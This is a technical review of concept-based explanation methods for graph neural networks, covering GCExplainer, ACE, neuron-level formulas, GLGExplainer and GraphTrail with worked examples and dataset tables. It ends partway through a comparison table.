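# Concept-based explanations for graph neural networks and their validation by human reviewers

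## Graph neural networks and the idea of a concept

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions about graphs, which are sets of nodes linked in pairs by edges. The nodes and edges can be atoms and bonds in a molecule, or people and friendships in a social network. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, fraud detection and climate modelling. Concept-based explanation is a way to find out what a GNN has learned. A program searches the trained network for recurring patterns, usually small pieces of graph, and a human reviewer looks at examples of each pattern and judges whether it is meaningful.

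Suppose a network correctly labels a molecule mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations in bacteria. A chemist finds a nitro group in the molecule, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, which chemists already associate with mutations. That would be a good reason for the label. But the molecule has thirty atoms, and the network may have relied on something else, such as a side chain that happened to be common among the mutagens in the training data but does nothing to DNA. If so, the network will make errors on new molecules in which the side chain and mutations no longer go together. The chemist therefore wants to know which feature the network used, but can't tell from the label.

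### How a GNN computes

Each node starts with features, a vector of numbers that describes it. For an atom these might simply encode which element it is. The network then updates every node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, a step known as message passing, and repeats this for a fixed number of layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split a layer into three operations: compute a message for each pair of neighbours, aggregate the messages that arrive at a node, and update the node. Leaving out edge types, that gives

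h′(v) = UPDATE( h(v), AGG{ MSG(h(v), h(u)) : u ∈ N(v) } )

Here h(v) is the current vector of node v, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, and h′(v) is the new vector. Neighbours have no particular order, so AGG has to be a function such as a sum, mean or maximum, which gives the same result whatever order they are listed in. Every node uses the same three functions, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size.

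In a row of three atoms, carbon–nitrogen–oxygen, each atom starts with a vector that has one slot per element. With the simplest functions, the message is the neighbour's vector, aggregation is addition, and the update adds the total to the node's own vector. Nitrogen has two neighbours, so its new vector is (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1). Carbon's only neighbour is nitrogen, so carbon's new vector is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0). A second layer repeats the procedure on the new vectors.

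| Node | Features | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |

A node's embedding is the vector it holds after one or more layers. In this toy case anyone can read the embeddings, because each slot still counts atoms. A real network multiplies the vectors by learned weights and passes them through a nonlinear function at every layer, after which the slots no longer stand for anything obvious. Most of the work in this field is aimed at recovering some of that legibility.

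The step after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, a small network turns each node's embedding into a class for that node (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). Graph classification assigns one label to the whole graph, so a readout function first compresses all the embeddings into a single vector, again by a sum, mean or maximum. With a sum, the three atoms above give (5, 7, 5). The chemist's question is harder to answer because mutagenicity is a graph-level label, and the readout has already mixed the nitro group with the rest of the molecule.

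The table also shows how far information travels. After one layer, carbon's vector has a zero in the oxygen slot because the oxygen is two bonds away. After two layers the slot holds a one, because information about the oxygen reached nitrogen's vector in the first layer and carbon's in the second. Each further layer extends the reach by one edge, so after L layers a node's embedding can depend only on nodes within L edges of it. This region is called the node's L-hop neighbourhood, or its receptive field.

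Some designs avoid this limit. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) surveys layers that reach several hops at once, rewire the graph, or let every node exchange information with every other. The limit holds for ordinary message passing, but only as an upper bound. According to *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025), a node's influence fades with distance even inside the receptive field, much as a pixel's does in image networks. A drawing of the L-hop neighbourhood therefore contains everything that could have influenced an embedding, probably including much that had little effect.

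### Local and global explanations

The earliest explanation methods for GNNs took one prediction at a time. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, returns a small subgraph, with a few of the node features, that matters most for a single prediction. It scores a candidate subgraph S by its mutual information with the predicted label Y:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network does not change, so H(Y) is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that leaves the prediction least uncertain when the network receives only that subgraph. Trying every subgraph is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the size of the graph. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent while penalising large subgraphs, and then drops the edges with low weights.

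The remaining edges may not form a connected subgraph, at least in graph classification. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, consider this a defect because people find disconnected pieces hard to understand. Their method, SubgraphX, searches only among connected subgraphs.

Both methods are local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. A global explanation covers a whole class or the whole model. A local method might highlight the nitro group in one molecule, which would reassure the chemist about that molecule but not show what the network does with the other four thousand. Inspecting the explanations one by one is slow, and the chemist still has to work out what they have in common.

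Ying and colleagues themselves made an early attempt to do better by proposing a class prototype. They pick a typical node of the class, align its explanation with those of other nodes in the class, and keep the shared structure. Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) object in *GCExplainer* that this uses only ten instances and depends on graph alignment, which is computationally very hard. Another early method, XGNN, generates a graph pattern that maximizes a chosen prediction. Yuan and colleagues find its patterns less precise because they do not come from any actual input.

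### Concepts, first in images

The approach that became popular came from image recognition. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wanted explanations in units larger than pixels, such as a wheel or a police logo. They worried about pixel-level explanations because, in an earlier experiment, people given identical ones had confidently drawn opposite conclusions.

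"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" describes a concept as hard to define precisely and lists three properties that one should have. Its examples should be meaningful on their own and mean roughly the same thing to different people. They should also resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. Finally, the concept should matter for predicting the class. For GNNs, it is enough to define a concept more loosely, as a pattern that a network represents in the same way across many inputs and that a person may be able to name. This definition leaves open whether the network also uses the pattern, which has to be tested.

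Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), has three steps.

1. **Segment.** ACE takes images of one class, fifty in their experiments, and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three resolutions are there to catch textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
2. **Cluster.** ACE enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations at one late layer. Segments with similar activations go into the same cluster, and ACE discards those that lie far from the centre.
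3. **Score and show.** ACE estimates how important each cluster is for the class, and people look at example segments from the clusters that score highest.

The second step matters most because it groups segments by the network's own activations. A cluster is therefore evidence about how the network represents images, as well as about how the images look. A cluster alone doesn't show that the concept affects any prediction, so ACE also uses a score called TCAV, the share of images in the class for which a small shift in the activations towards the concept raises the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues also deleted the five most important concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of them. They also asked participants whether the clusters made sense.

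The chemist's problem also appears in one of their results. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked fifty training images and found a jersey in 48. Nobody had asked about jerseys beforehand, so methods that test only the concepts people propose would probably have missed this. That is the best argument for letting a program find the concepts first.

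ACE has to split an image into segments before clustering. GCExplainer, the graph version of ACE, clusters node embeddings directly, because a GNN already produces a vector for each node that summarises its neighbourhood.

### The test data

Papers on GNN concepts reuse the same few datasets, most of which are synthetic. To make one, researchers generate a random graph and attach copies of a motif, a small recurring subgraph, so that the motif determines the labels. They can then check explanations against the motif.

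Ying and colleagues built four synthetic datasets for node classification. BA-Shapes starts with a 300-node Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, a random graph in which a few nodes have many links. Attaching 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, brings the total to 700 nodes, and 70 random edges are then added. The four classes are the top, middle and bottom of a house, and the base graph. The top of a house is two edges from the bottom, so a one-layer network cannot capture the whole house in the top node's embedding. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and labels each node by its graph and its role, which makes eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches 80 three-by-three grids. Later papers add a fifth dataset, BA-Grid, which attaches the grids to a BA graph, and usually credit it to the GNNExplainer paper, although that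 paper describes only the first four.

The synthetic sets for graph classification come from Longa and colleagues:

- **Grid** asks whether a BA graph has a three-by-three grid attached. The graphs without a grid get larger bases, so that both classes have the same average size and a network cannot succeed by counting nodes.
- **Grid-House** attaches a grid or a house to the negative graphs and both to the positive ones.
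- **STARS** asks how many star shapes a random graph contains: one, two, or three to four.
- **House-Colour** gives nodes colours. One house in each graph is a single colour, blue in the negative class and green in the positive.

The two real-world datasets are Mutagenicity, which Ying and colleagues call MUTAG, and Reddit-Binary. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules labelled by their effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Reddit-Binary contains 2,000 discussion threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges, and the task is to distinguish question-and-answer forums from general discussion.

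Except for Tree-Cycles, the sizes below follow Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, with averages rounded.

| Dataset | Size | Classes | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1 graph, 700 nodes | 4 | House, planted |
| BA-Community | 1 graph, 1,400 nodes | 8 | House, planted |
| BA-Grid | 1 graph, 1,020 nodes | 2 | Grid, planted |
| Tree-Cycles | 1 graph, 991 nodes | 2 | Six-node ring, planted |
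| Tree-Grid | 1 graph, 1,231 nodes | 2 | Grid, planted |
| Grid | 2,000 graphs, about 22 nodes each | 2 | Grid, planted |
| Grid-House | 1,000 graphs, about 123 nodes each | 2 | Grid and house, planted |
| STARS | 1,500 graphs, about 64 nodes each | 3 | Star, planted |
| House-Colour | 1,000 graphs, about 47 nodes each | 2 | Single-colour house, planted |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 graphs, about 30 nodes each | 2 | Carbon ring, NO₂, NH₂, suggested |
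| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 graphs, about 430 nodes each | 2 | Stars and trees, suggested |

The papers describe these datasets a little carelessly. Magister and Liò list 871 nodes for Tree-Cycles, but a 511-node tree with 80 six-node rings has 991. They also swap the two colours in House-Colour. Both they and *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) list 2,000 graphs for Grid, while Longa and colleagues describe 1,000. These discrepancies don't change any conclusions, but they make small differences between papers hard to interpret.

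A more serious limitation is that planted motifs define the labels, but the network may have learned to predict them from something else. *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) points out that in Grid-House, a grid contains four four-node cycles and a house contains one, so a graph with both has five. A network could therefore separate the classes by counting these cycles, without representing a house.

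The two real-world datasets have no ground-truth explanations. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* and instead use the motifs that Ying and colleagues had suggested. For Mutagenicity, those were carbon rings and the groups NO₂ and NH₂, although later papers tend to drop NH₂. For Reddit-Binary, they were a few joined stars, representing two or three busy users who each answer many others, and tree-like patterns, representing general discussion. These motifs are reasonable guesses, but GNNExplainer had already highlighted them in example graphs, so a second method that finds them agrees with GNNExplainer but is not necessarily correct.

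Magister and Liò recovered the nitro group as a concept in Mutagenicity. In the same network they found another concept, a repeated substructure that appeared in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, and none of the suggested motifs explains its role. The nitro group appeared among the concepts at the second of three layers but not at the third. Magister and Liò suspect that the third layer's wider receptive field obscured such a small group.

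## Finding concepts by clustering node embeddings

Magister and colleagues introduced GCExplainer in 2021 as a graph version of ACE. It was the first method to extract concepts from a GNN, and later papers use it as a benchmark. The method is post-hoc, meaning it works on a trained network without changing it. It relies on the network giving similar embeddings to nodes that play the same role, such as the roofs of different houses in BA-Shapes.

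### The algorithm

GCExplainer takes a trained GNN and a dataset and works in five steps.

1. Run the network over the whole dataset and save every node's embedding from the last message-passing layer. For BA-Shapes, this gives 700 vectors of 20 numbers each.
2. Sort the vectors into k clusters with an algorithm called k-means. The user sets k.
3. Treat each cluster as a concept. To show it to a reviewer, draw the neighbourhoods of the nodes closest to the cluster's centre.
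4. To explain the prediction for one node, look up its cluster and show that concept.
5. To explain a class, calculate what share of its nodes falls in each cluster.

k-means looks for compact clusters. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the embeddings and the centres of their clusters:

J = Σⱼ Σ_{v ∈ Cⱼ} ‖h(v) − μⱼ‖²

Here Cⱼ is the set of nodes in cluster j, h(v) is the embedding of node v, and μⱼ is the average embedding in the cluster. The algorithm starts from k centres, usually chosen at random. It assigns every node to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average embedding of its nodes, and repeats until nothing changes.

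The clustering does not use the graph's edges, so two nodes with similar embeddings share a cluster even if they are at opposite ends of the graph or in different molecules. A cluster can therefore serve as a global explanation.

For the class explanation in the fifth step, the share of concept j in class c is

share(j, c) = (nodes of class c in cluster j) / (all nodes of class c)

BA-Shapes has 80 houses, with 160 bottom nodes in total. If one cluster held all the bottom nodes on one side of the houses and another cluster held the rest, each concept would have a 50% share of the class. Magister and colleagues suggest calculating the shares with both the true labels and the predicted ones, because a difference may point to a fault in the network. If a cluster of base-graph nodes supplied a tenth of the nodes predicted to be "bottom" but none of the real ones, a reviewer could look at that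 cluster to see what the network was misclassifying as part of a house.

### What changes from ACE

| Step | ACE | GCExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 50 images of one class | All nodes in the dataset, from every class |
| Unit | A segment cut from an image | A node, left in its graph |
| Vector | Activations at a late layer | Embedding from the last message-passing layer |
| Clustering | k-means, 25 clusters | k-means, 10 or 30 clusters |
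| Cleaning | Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, drop rare clusters | None |
| Importance | TCAV score | Share of nodes in the cluster |

ACE cuts its images into segments and resizes each one to the standard input size, with grey padding, so the network has to process inputs quite unlike its training images. GCExplainer clusters the vectors that the network computed for the nodes of an intact graph, so it doesn't need to cut up or resize its inputs.

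The drawback is that a node's embedding may depend on anything in its L-hop neighbourhood, and the clustering doesn't show which part mattered. With ACE, by contrast, a reviewer can see exactly which pixels went into the network.

Data that do not start out as graphs may still need segmentation. In *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023) applied GCExplainer to networks that predict cancer from stained slides of breast tissue. Their pipeline first segments each slide with HoVer-Net and builds a graph from the result. Any segmentation error becomes part of the graph, and clustering the embeddings afterwards can't reveal it.

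The most important difference is probably in the last row of the table. ACE tests whether shifting the activations towards a concept would raise the class score, while GCExplainer only counts the nodes in each concept. Magister and colleagues give the example of a 53-atom molecule from Mutagenicity whose atoms fall into six of the 30 concepts. The most common concept covers 33 atoms, and its examples show rows of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached. They consider this concept indicative of the prediction and note that it forms a ring with the second most common concept. But carbon and hydrogen make up most of an ordinary organic molecule, mutagenic or not. Comparing the concept's share in the two classes would help a little, since a pattern equally common in both is a poor candidate for explaining the prediction, but even a large difference wouldn't show whether the network uses the pattern.

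### A worked example on BA-Shapes

In BA-Shapes, an edge normally joins one of a house's two middle nodes to the base graph, which makes the house asymmetric. One bottom node is directly below the attached middle node (the near side), and the other is on the opposite side (the far side). GCExplainer can put these two nodes in different clusters, even though both are labelled "bottom" and have two neighbours.

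A simplified network shows why. Magister and Liò mention that nodes in purely structural datasets like this one all start with the same features, a vector of ones. In the simplified network, each node starts with a single 1, and each layer adds the values of a node's neighbours to its own, as in the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen example. The values also depend on the base graph, which grows with five edges per new node in two implementations of the dataset, DGL's *BAShapeDataset* and Debian's *ba_shapes.py*. This gives the average base node about ten neighbours, and the table assumes exactly ten for every base node involved.

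| Node | Neighbours | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 2 | 3 | 12 | 53 |
| Middle, attached | 4 | 5 | 26 | 179 |
| Middle, far side | 3 | 4 | 15 | 63 |
| Bottom, near side | 2 | 3 | 11 | 47 |
| Bottom, far side | 2 | 3 | 10 | 36 |

After one layer, a node's value depends only on its number of neighbours, so the roof and the two bottom nodes have the same value. In the second layer, the near bottom node receives a 5 from the attached middle node, while the far one receives a 4 from the other middle node, because only the attached node has an edge to the base graph. The third layer widens the gap from 1 to 11, because the attached middle node's value now includes the large value of its neighbour in the base graph.

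Whether k-means separates the two bottom nodes depends on k. If all 80 houses looked like this one and the base nodes were left out, k-means with k = 3, the number of house classes, would not reproduce those classes. It would put the two bottom nodes together (36 and 47), the roof with the far middle node (53 and 63), and the attached middle node on its own. With four clusters, the near bottom node (47) would join the roof (53), although they belong to different classes. Each position would get its own cluster only at k = 5.

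A real network has learned weights and longer vectors, so the distances will differ, and the base nodes also take up clusters. Magister and colleagues still found the same distinction in their trained network. Among the ten clusters for BA-Shapes, some showed houses with the attaching edge on the near side of the clustered node and others on the far side. In 2022, Magister and colleagues used a different extraction method and found near and far versions of both middle and bottom nodes.

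Without the attaching edge, the house would be symmetrical and the two bottom nodes would have identical embeddings after any number of layers. This effect appears in BA-Grid, where several of the drawings Magister and colleagues made for one concept contain two clustered nodes in the same grid because the two occupy equivalent positions.

The two clusters show that the embeddings contain information about which side of the house is attached. They don't show that the network uses this information, because a later layer may well ignore it. The stripped-down network above separates the two sides without any training, just by adding up neighbours. The task gives no reason to separate them either, since both are "bottom".

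### Comparing clustering methods, layers and reductions

Magister and colleagues tested their design by listing eight house concepts in advance and counting how many each variant recovered. Three were a plain house seen from the roof, a middle node or a bottom node. The other five included the attaching edge and were seen from the roof, a middle node on the near or far side, or a bottom node on the near or far side.

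They clustered the embeddings from each layer separately and compared the raw embeddings with versions compressed by PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep similar points close together. They also tried two other clustering algorithms in place of k-means. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every node in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar pair of clusters. DBSCAN finds dense regions of points separated by sparse ones.

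With k-means, the number of concepts recovered out of eight was:

| Embeddings | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| PCA | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| t-SNE | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| UMAP | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN recovered none of the eight in any of these combinations.

It isn't entirely clear which network produced these numbers. The GCExplainer paper describes its BA-Shapes network as three message-passing layers followed by a linear layer, four in total, but the table has five. The 2022 paper by Magister and colleagues lists four message-passing layers for this dataset and says it follows the GCExplainer models. If the network in the table also had four, the fourth column is the last message-passing layer and the fifth is the linear one. GCExplainer's standard setting would then have found five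 of the eight concepts, the best result for raw embeddings.

Finding five out of eight may also be better than it sounds, because it isn't obvious that a perfect method would find all eight. A house has five nodes and so only five positions, as in the worked example. The three plain houses on the list lack the attaching edge, but every house in the dataset has that edge. A plain house could appear in a drawing that stops short of the edge, or could stand for a cluster that mixes the two sides.

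The counts support clustering a late layer, though not very strongly. Raw embeddings, PCA and UMAP all do better in the third and fourth layers than in the first two. With t-SNE, the first three layers do equally well, which Magister and colleagues concede goes against their assumption.

The counts don't favour raw embeddings either, since t-SNE does better at every layer. Magister and colleagues kept the raw embeddings because compression loses information, the best technique seemed to vary between datasets, and k-means on raw embeddings had the highest completeness (how well the concepts predict the labels) on BA-Shapes. These reasons are sensible, but someone who mainly wants to see fine distinctions between roles might reasonably try t-SNE or UMAP as well.

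The failure of the other two algorithms is harder to interpret. Their clusters tended to contain the nodes of a single house, whereas k-means grouped nodes with the same role from many houses. A cluster that contains one house is only a local explanation, so it is useless for finding concepts. Hierarchical clustering again did badly on Reddit-Binary, where it produced concepts from only one class and the nodes in a cluster did not have similar neighbourhoods.

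Magister and colleagues attribute the difference to k-means minimising the variance within clusters. That can't fully explain it, because they also ran hierarchical clustering with Ward's method, which chooses merges to keep the same variance low. Another possible cause is the number of clusters, which differed between algorithms. They chose it for hierarchical clustering by inspecting a tree diagram of the merges, while DBSCAN doesn't take a number of clusters, only a distance threshold and a minimum number of points. They acknowledge that this affected the results. The experiment is a good reason to start with k-means, but it doesn't show that the other algorithms would fail with better settings.

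### Weaknesses

The user has to choose k before seeing any concepts. A low k merges different roles, as in the worked example, and a high k splits one role into several. Magister and colleagues tried values from 5 to 30 and noticed redundant concepts above 10. They settled on 10 for most of the node-classification datasets, and on 30 for BA-Community and the two real-world datasets. They relied partly on already knowing the motifs, which a chemist with a new dataset would not know.

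It can be hard to tell a redundant concept from a real distinction. Ghorbani and colleagues had this difficulty with ACE, which returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high importance. They left open whether the network represents the three differently or they should count as one. The same question applies to the near and far bottom nodes. Newer designs still have this problem. *Subgraph Concept Networks* describes a network that divides each graph into a preset number of parts. On Grid-House, the network put the grid and the house into the same part, possibly because the preset number was too low.

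Results also vary between runs. k-means stops when no single reassignment or move of a centre improves the clusters, and its result depends on where the centres started. On Reddit-Binary with k = 20, Magister and colleagues got completeness scores of 0.948, 0.938 and 0.940 from settings that should have given identical clusters. The scores are close, but two runs can score alike and still divide the nodes differently. Clusters are also numbered arbitrarily, so concept 3 in one run may be concept 7 in the next, and a reviewer who has named the concepts has to match them up again.

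Each node gets exactly one concept. If a carbon atom belongs to a ring and also carries a nitro group, a chemist would want to see both facts. k-means might group the atom with other ring atoms or with other atoms next to nitro groups. It might also form a cluster for the combination if there are enough atoms with both features and k is high enough. Magister and colleagues consider the restriction to one concept per node the main limitation of their 2022 method and point out that it applies equally to GCExplainer and ACE. k-means also assigns unusual nodes to the nearest centre even if they fit none of the clusters, and GCExplainer has no equivalent of ACE's step for removing outliers.

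Base-graph nodes can take up many of the clusters. Magister and colleagues blame this for the low completeness score of 0.678 on BA-Community, noting that the 600 base nodes make up only two of the eight classes, while the houses make up the other six. The houses contain more nodes (800), so the base graph more likely dominates because its nodes differ more from one another. The houses are nearly identical, whereas some base nodes have a handful of neighbours and others have dozens. K-means minimises squared distances, and splitting a large, scattered group reduces these distances more than separating two roles whose embeddings lie close together.

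Clustering handles rare patterns worst. The random edges in BA-Shapes occasionally connect a house to the base graph through its roof. Magister and colleagues found that their 2022 network, which learns its concepts during training and needs only an upper limit on their number, had a separate concept for one such house. They report that GCExplainer did not reveal rare concepts. Devoting one of ten clusters to a single node hardly reduces J unless the node is very far from all the others. ACE deliberately discards rare clusters, on the grounds that a patch of grass in one photograph has little to do with police vans. Discarding them is riskier for molecules, because a chemical group that occurs in only a few molecules may still be what makes those few mutagenic.

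Finally, clustering nodes gives only an indirect view of graph classification. Magister and colleagues still advise against clustering the whole-graph vectors from the readout (pooling) step, because every example of a concept would then be an entire graph, and someone would have to work out what the graphs in a cluster have in common.

The pooled vectors may not form useful clusters. *Subgraph Concept Networks* reports that earlier work found no meaningful structure after pooling, and attributes this to taking the mean, which dilutes the signal from informative nodes. For example, the three atoms of a nitro group contribute a tenth of the average in a 30-atom molecule and a twentieth in a 60-atom molecule. But dilution can't explain any loss of structure in GCExplainer's own networks for Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, which took the maximum instead. Taking the maximum preserves a strong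 signal, but the pooled vector no longer shows which node it came from or how many nodes shared it.

Magister and Liò instead describe a graph by how many of its nodes fall under each concept. They prefer counts to a list of the concepts present because some tasks depend on how often a pattern occurs, as in STARS, where the label is the number of stars. The counts do not record how the concepts connect, so two molecules with the same groups in different arrangements can have the same description.

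## Finding concepts in neurons, local explanations and sparse features

GCExplainer gives each node exactly one concept, and a person still has to work out what the drawings of each concept have in common. Other post-hoc methods look for concepts in single neurons, in the output of local explainers, in the trees that message passing follows, and in sparse combinations of neurons.

Two of these methods, GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, also produce a logical formula for each class. Researchers judge such a formula by its fidelity, the share of graphs for which it gives the same class as the network, whether or not that class is correct.

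### Single neurons

A neuron in a GNN layer is one dimension of the node embedding. A layer with 64-dimensional embeddings has 64 neurons, and each neuron has a value, called its activation, at every node. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons whose activations match a pattern that a person could describe.

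The method needs a person to write a list of simple yes-or-no properties for each dataset. For molecules, the list includes "is nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens" and "has three neighbours". For each neuron, the program then does the following.

1. Score every property on the list, and its negation, against the neuron.
2. Keep the ten best, extend each with AND or OR and another property, and score the longer formulas.
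3. Repeat up to a set length. The formula with the highest score becomes the neuron's concept.

The score has two factors:

score = |C ∩ A| / |C ∪ A| × (activation on C ∩ A) / (total activation)

C is the set of nodes that satisfy the formula, and A is the set of nodes where the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. The program tries several thresholds, averages the score over all graphs, and keeps the best result.

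Nitrobenzene without its hydrogens is a ring of six carbons with a nitro group attached. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.9 at each oxygen, 0.6 at the nitrogen, 0.4 at the carbon next to it, and 0.04 at each of the other five carbons. The total is 3.0. With a threshold of 0.3, four atoms are active.

| Formula | Atoms that satisfy it | Overlap | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
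| Is oxygen | O, O | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.8/3.0 = 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Is oxygen, or is next to two oxygens | O, O, N | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2.4/3.0 = 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Is nitrogen, or is next to nitrogen | N, O, O, C | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2.8/3.0 = 0.93 | 0.93 |

The second factor stops a high threshold from making a poor formula look good. At a threshold of 0.7, only the oxygens are active, so "is oxygen" overlaps with them perfectly. But the oxygens have only 60% of the activation, so the score is 0.60.

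The winning formula here doesn't mention oxygen, although a chemist would probably call this a nitro neuron. One molecule isn't enough to tell which description is right. In a molecule with an NH₂ group and no nitro group, the formula would still match the nitrogen and its neighbours. If the neuron stayed inactive there, the formula would score zero on that molecule, which is why the average over the dataset matters.

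Xuanyuan and colleagues tested the method on datasets including MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by mutagenicity that is separate from the larger Mutagenicity dataset. They found a neuron for the nitro group, one for carbon rings, and one for everything else. The list of properties for molecules doesn't include rings, so a formula can only approximate a ring through elements and numbers of neighbours.

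Their results for IMDB-Binary, a dataset of film actors' networks labelled "action" or "romance", show how little a formula can reveal about a neuron's role. Many neurons got a perfect score from formulas that only count neighbours. One of these neurons responds to nodes with at most seven neighbours and strongly indicates action, while another responds to nodes with at most five and strongly indicates romance. A reviewer who read only the formulas would think the two neurons represent almost the same concept.

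The MUTAG network also had at least three neurons that detect nitro groups. This makes it hard to measure a neuron's importance by deleting it, because the others still carry the information. Xuanyuan and colleagues instead measured how much a neuron's contribution differs between the classes. The most important neurons tended to score around 0.5, which a formula could get from an overlap of 0.7 and an activation share of 0.7. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider this good enough for an explanation, but the formulas still leave out a fair amount of what these neurons do.

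Training a network on MUTAG for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100 did not change its test accuracy but made its neurons much harder to match with formulas. Someone who intends to inspect a network might reasonably stop training once accuracy levels off.

### Formulas over local explanations

GLGExplainer looks for what the local explanations of many graphs have in common. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) describe its five steps in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*.

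1. Run a local explainer on every graph. They used PGExplainer, which, like GNNExplainer, gives each edge a weight. Drop the edges with low weights and treat each connected piece that remains as a separate local explanation.
2. Pass each piece through a second, small GNN, which turns it into a vector of ten numbers.
3. Assign the piece to the nearest of several prototypes, which are learned vectors in the same space. A prototype and the pieces assigned to it form a concept.
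4. Record which prototypes occur in each graph, and train a small logic network to predict the original GNN's output from this record.
5. Read a formula for each class from the logic network's truth table.

The second GNN, the prototypes and the logic network train together, so pieces end up in the same group partly because they help predict the same output, even if they look different. For instance, one prototype collected pieces that contained at least two different motifs.

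The main test used BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 BA graphs to which Azzolin and colleagues attached houses, grids and wheels. Graphs with exactly two of the three motifs belong to class 1, and all others belong to class 0. GLGExplainer's formulas reached a fidelity of 0.96 on test graphs and matched the true rule, except that they put graphs with all three motifs in class 1.

The exception was a mistake by the network, which had misclassified every training graph that contained all three motifs. Such graphs were rare and didn't occur in the test set, so the network's test accuracy of 0.99 didn't reveal the problem. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because a method that only recovered the rule behind the labels would have missed the error.

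The result for Mutagenicity is weaker. With two prototypes, one for NO₂ and one for everything else, the formula classified a molecule as mutagenic whenever it contained NO₂. Its predictions matched the network's on 81% of test molecules. But Azzolin and colleagues had chosen PGExplainer's threshold to recover the expected motifs as well as possible, so the presence of NO₂ in the formula partly reflects that choice.

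They also used wearable-sensor data from a French hospital to build a dataset of 1,760 small contact networks, each centred on a doctor or a nurse. The GNN had to predict whether the central person was a doctor or a nurse, with that person's role hidden. The formulas reached a fidelity of 0.85 and, as one might expect, showed nurses meeting mainly other nurses and patients.

### Formulas over trees

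*GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) proposed using computation trees as the candidate concepts, and it doesn't need a local explainer. A computation tree starts at one node and branches to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, for as many steps as the network has layers. In the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen example, carbon's two-layer tree has carbon at the root, nitrogen below it, and carbon and oxygen below nitrogen. Carbon appears twice because nitrogen passes information about carbon back to it.

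In an ordinary message-passing network, two nodes with identical trees always get identical embeddings, so the trees contain everything that can distinguish nodes. Each node has one tree, so there are at most as many candidates as nodes in the dataset, far fewer than the number of possible subgraphs.

GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a group contributes. With m distinct trees in total, the value of tree i is

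ψ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of trees that doesn't contain i. V(S) measures how well the GNN predicts the labels when its readout includes only nodes whose trees are in S. It is the negative of the usual training loss, so higher is better.

Suppose there are only two trees, A and B, and V is −0.7 for neither, −0.3 for A alone, −0.6 for B alone and −0.1 for both. Adding A improves V by 0.4 if A comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 0.45. B's Shapley value is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15. Real datasets have too many sets of trees to try them all, so GraphTrail estimates the values from a sample.

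The program then keeps the k trees with the highest values and searches for a formula that joins them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. The search penalises long formulas and disagreements with the network. Picking trees at random instead of by value lowered fidelity on Mutagenicity from 0.72 to 0.55.

In GraphTrail, V uses the true labels, so a tree that causes the network to make errors gets a low value and probably won't appear in the formula. GraphTrail may therefore be worse than GLGExplainer at catching the kind of mistake that Azzolin and colleagues found.

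Armgaan and colleagues also reran GLGExplainer. The table compares the fidelity scores, with NCI1 a set of 4,110 molecules labelled by anticancer activity.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, original paper | GLGExplainer, rerun | Rerun, using one drawn subgraph per concept | GraphTrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
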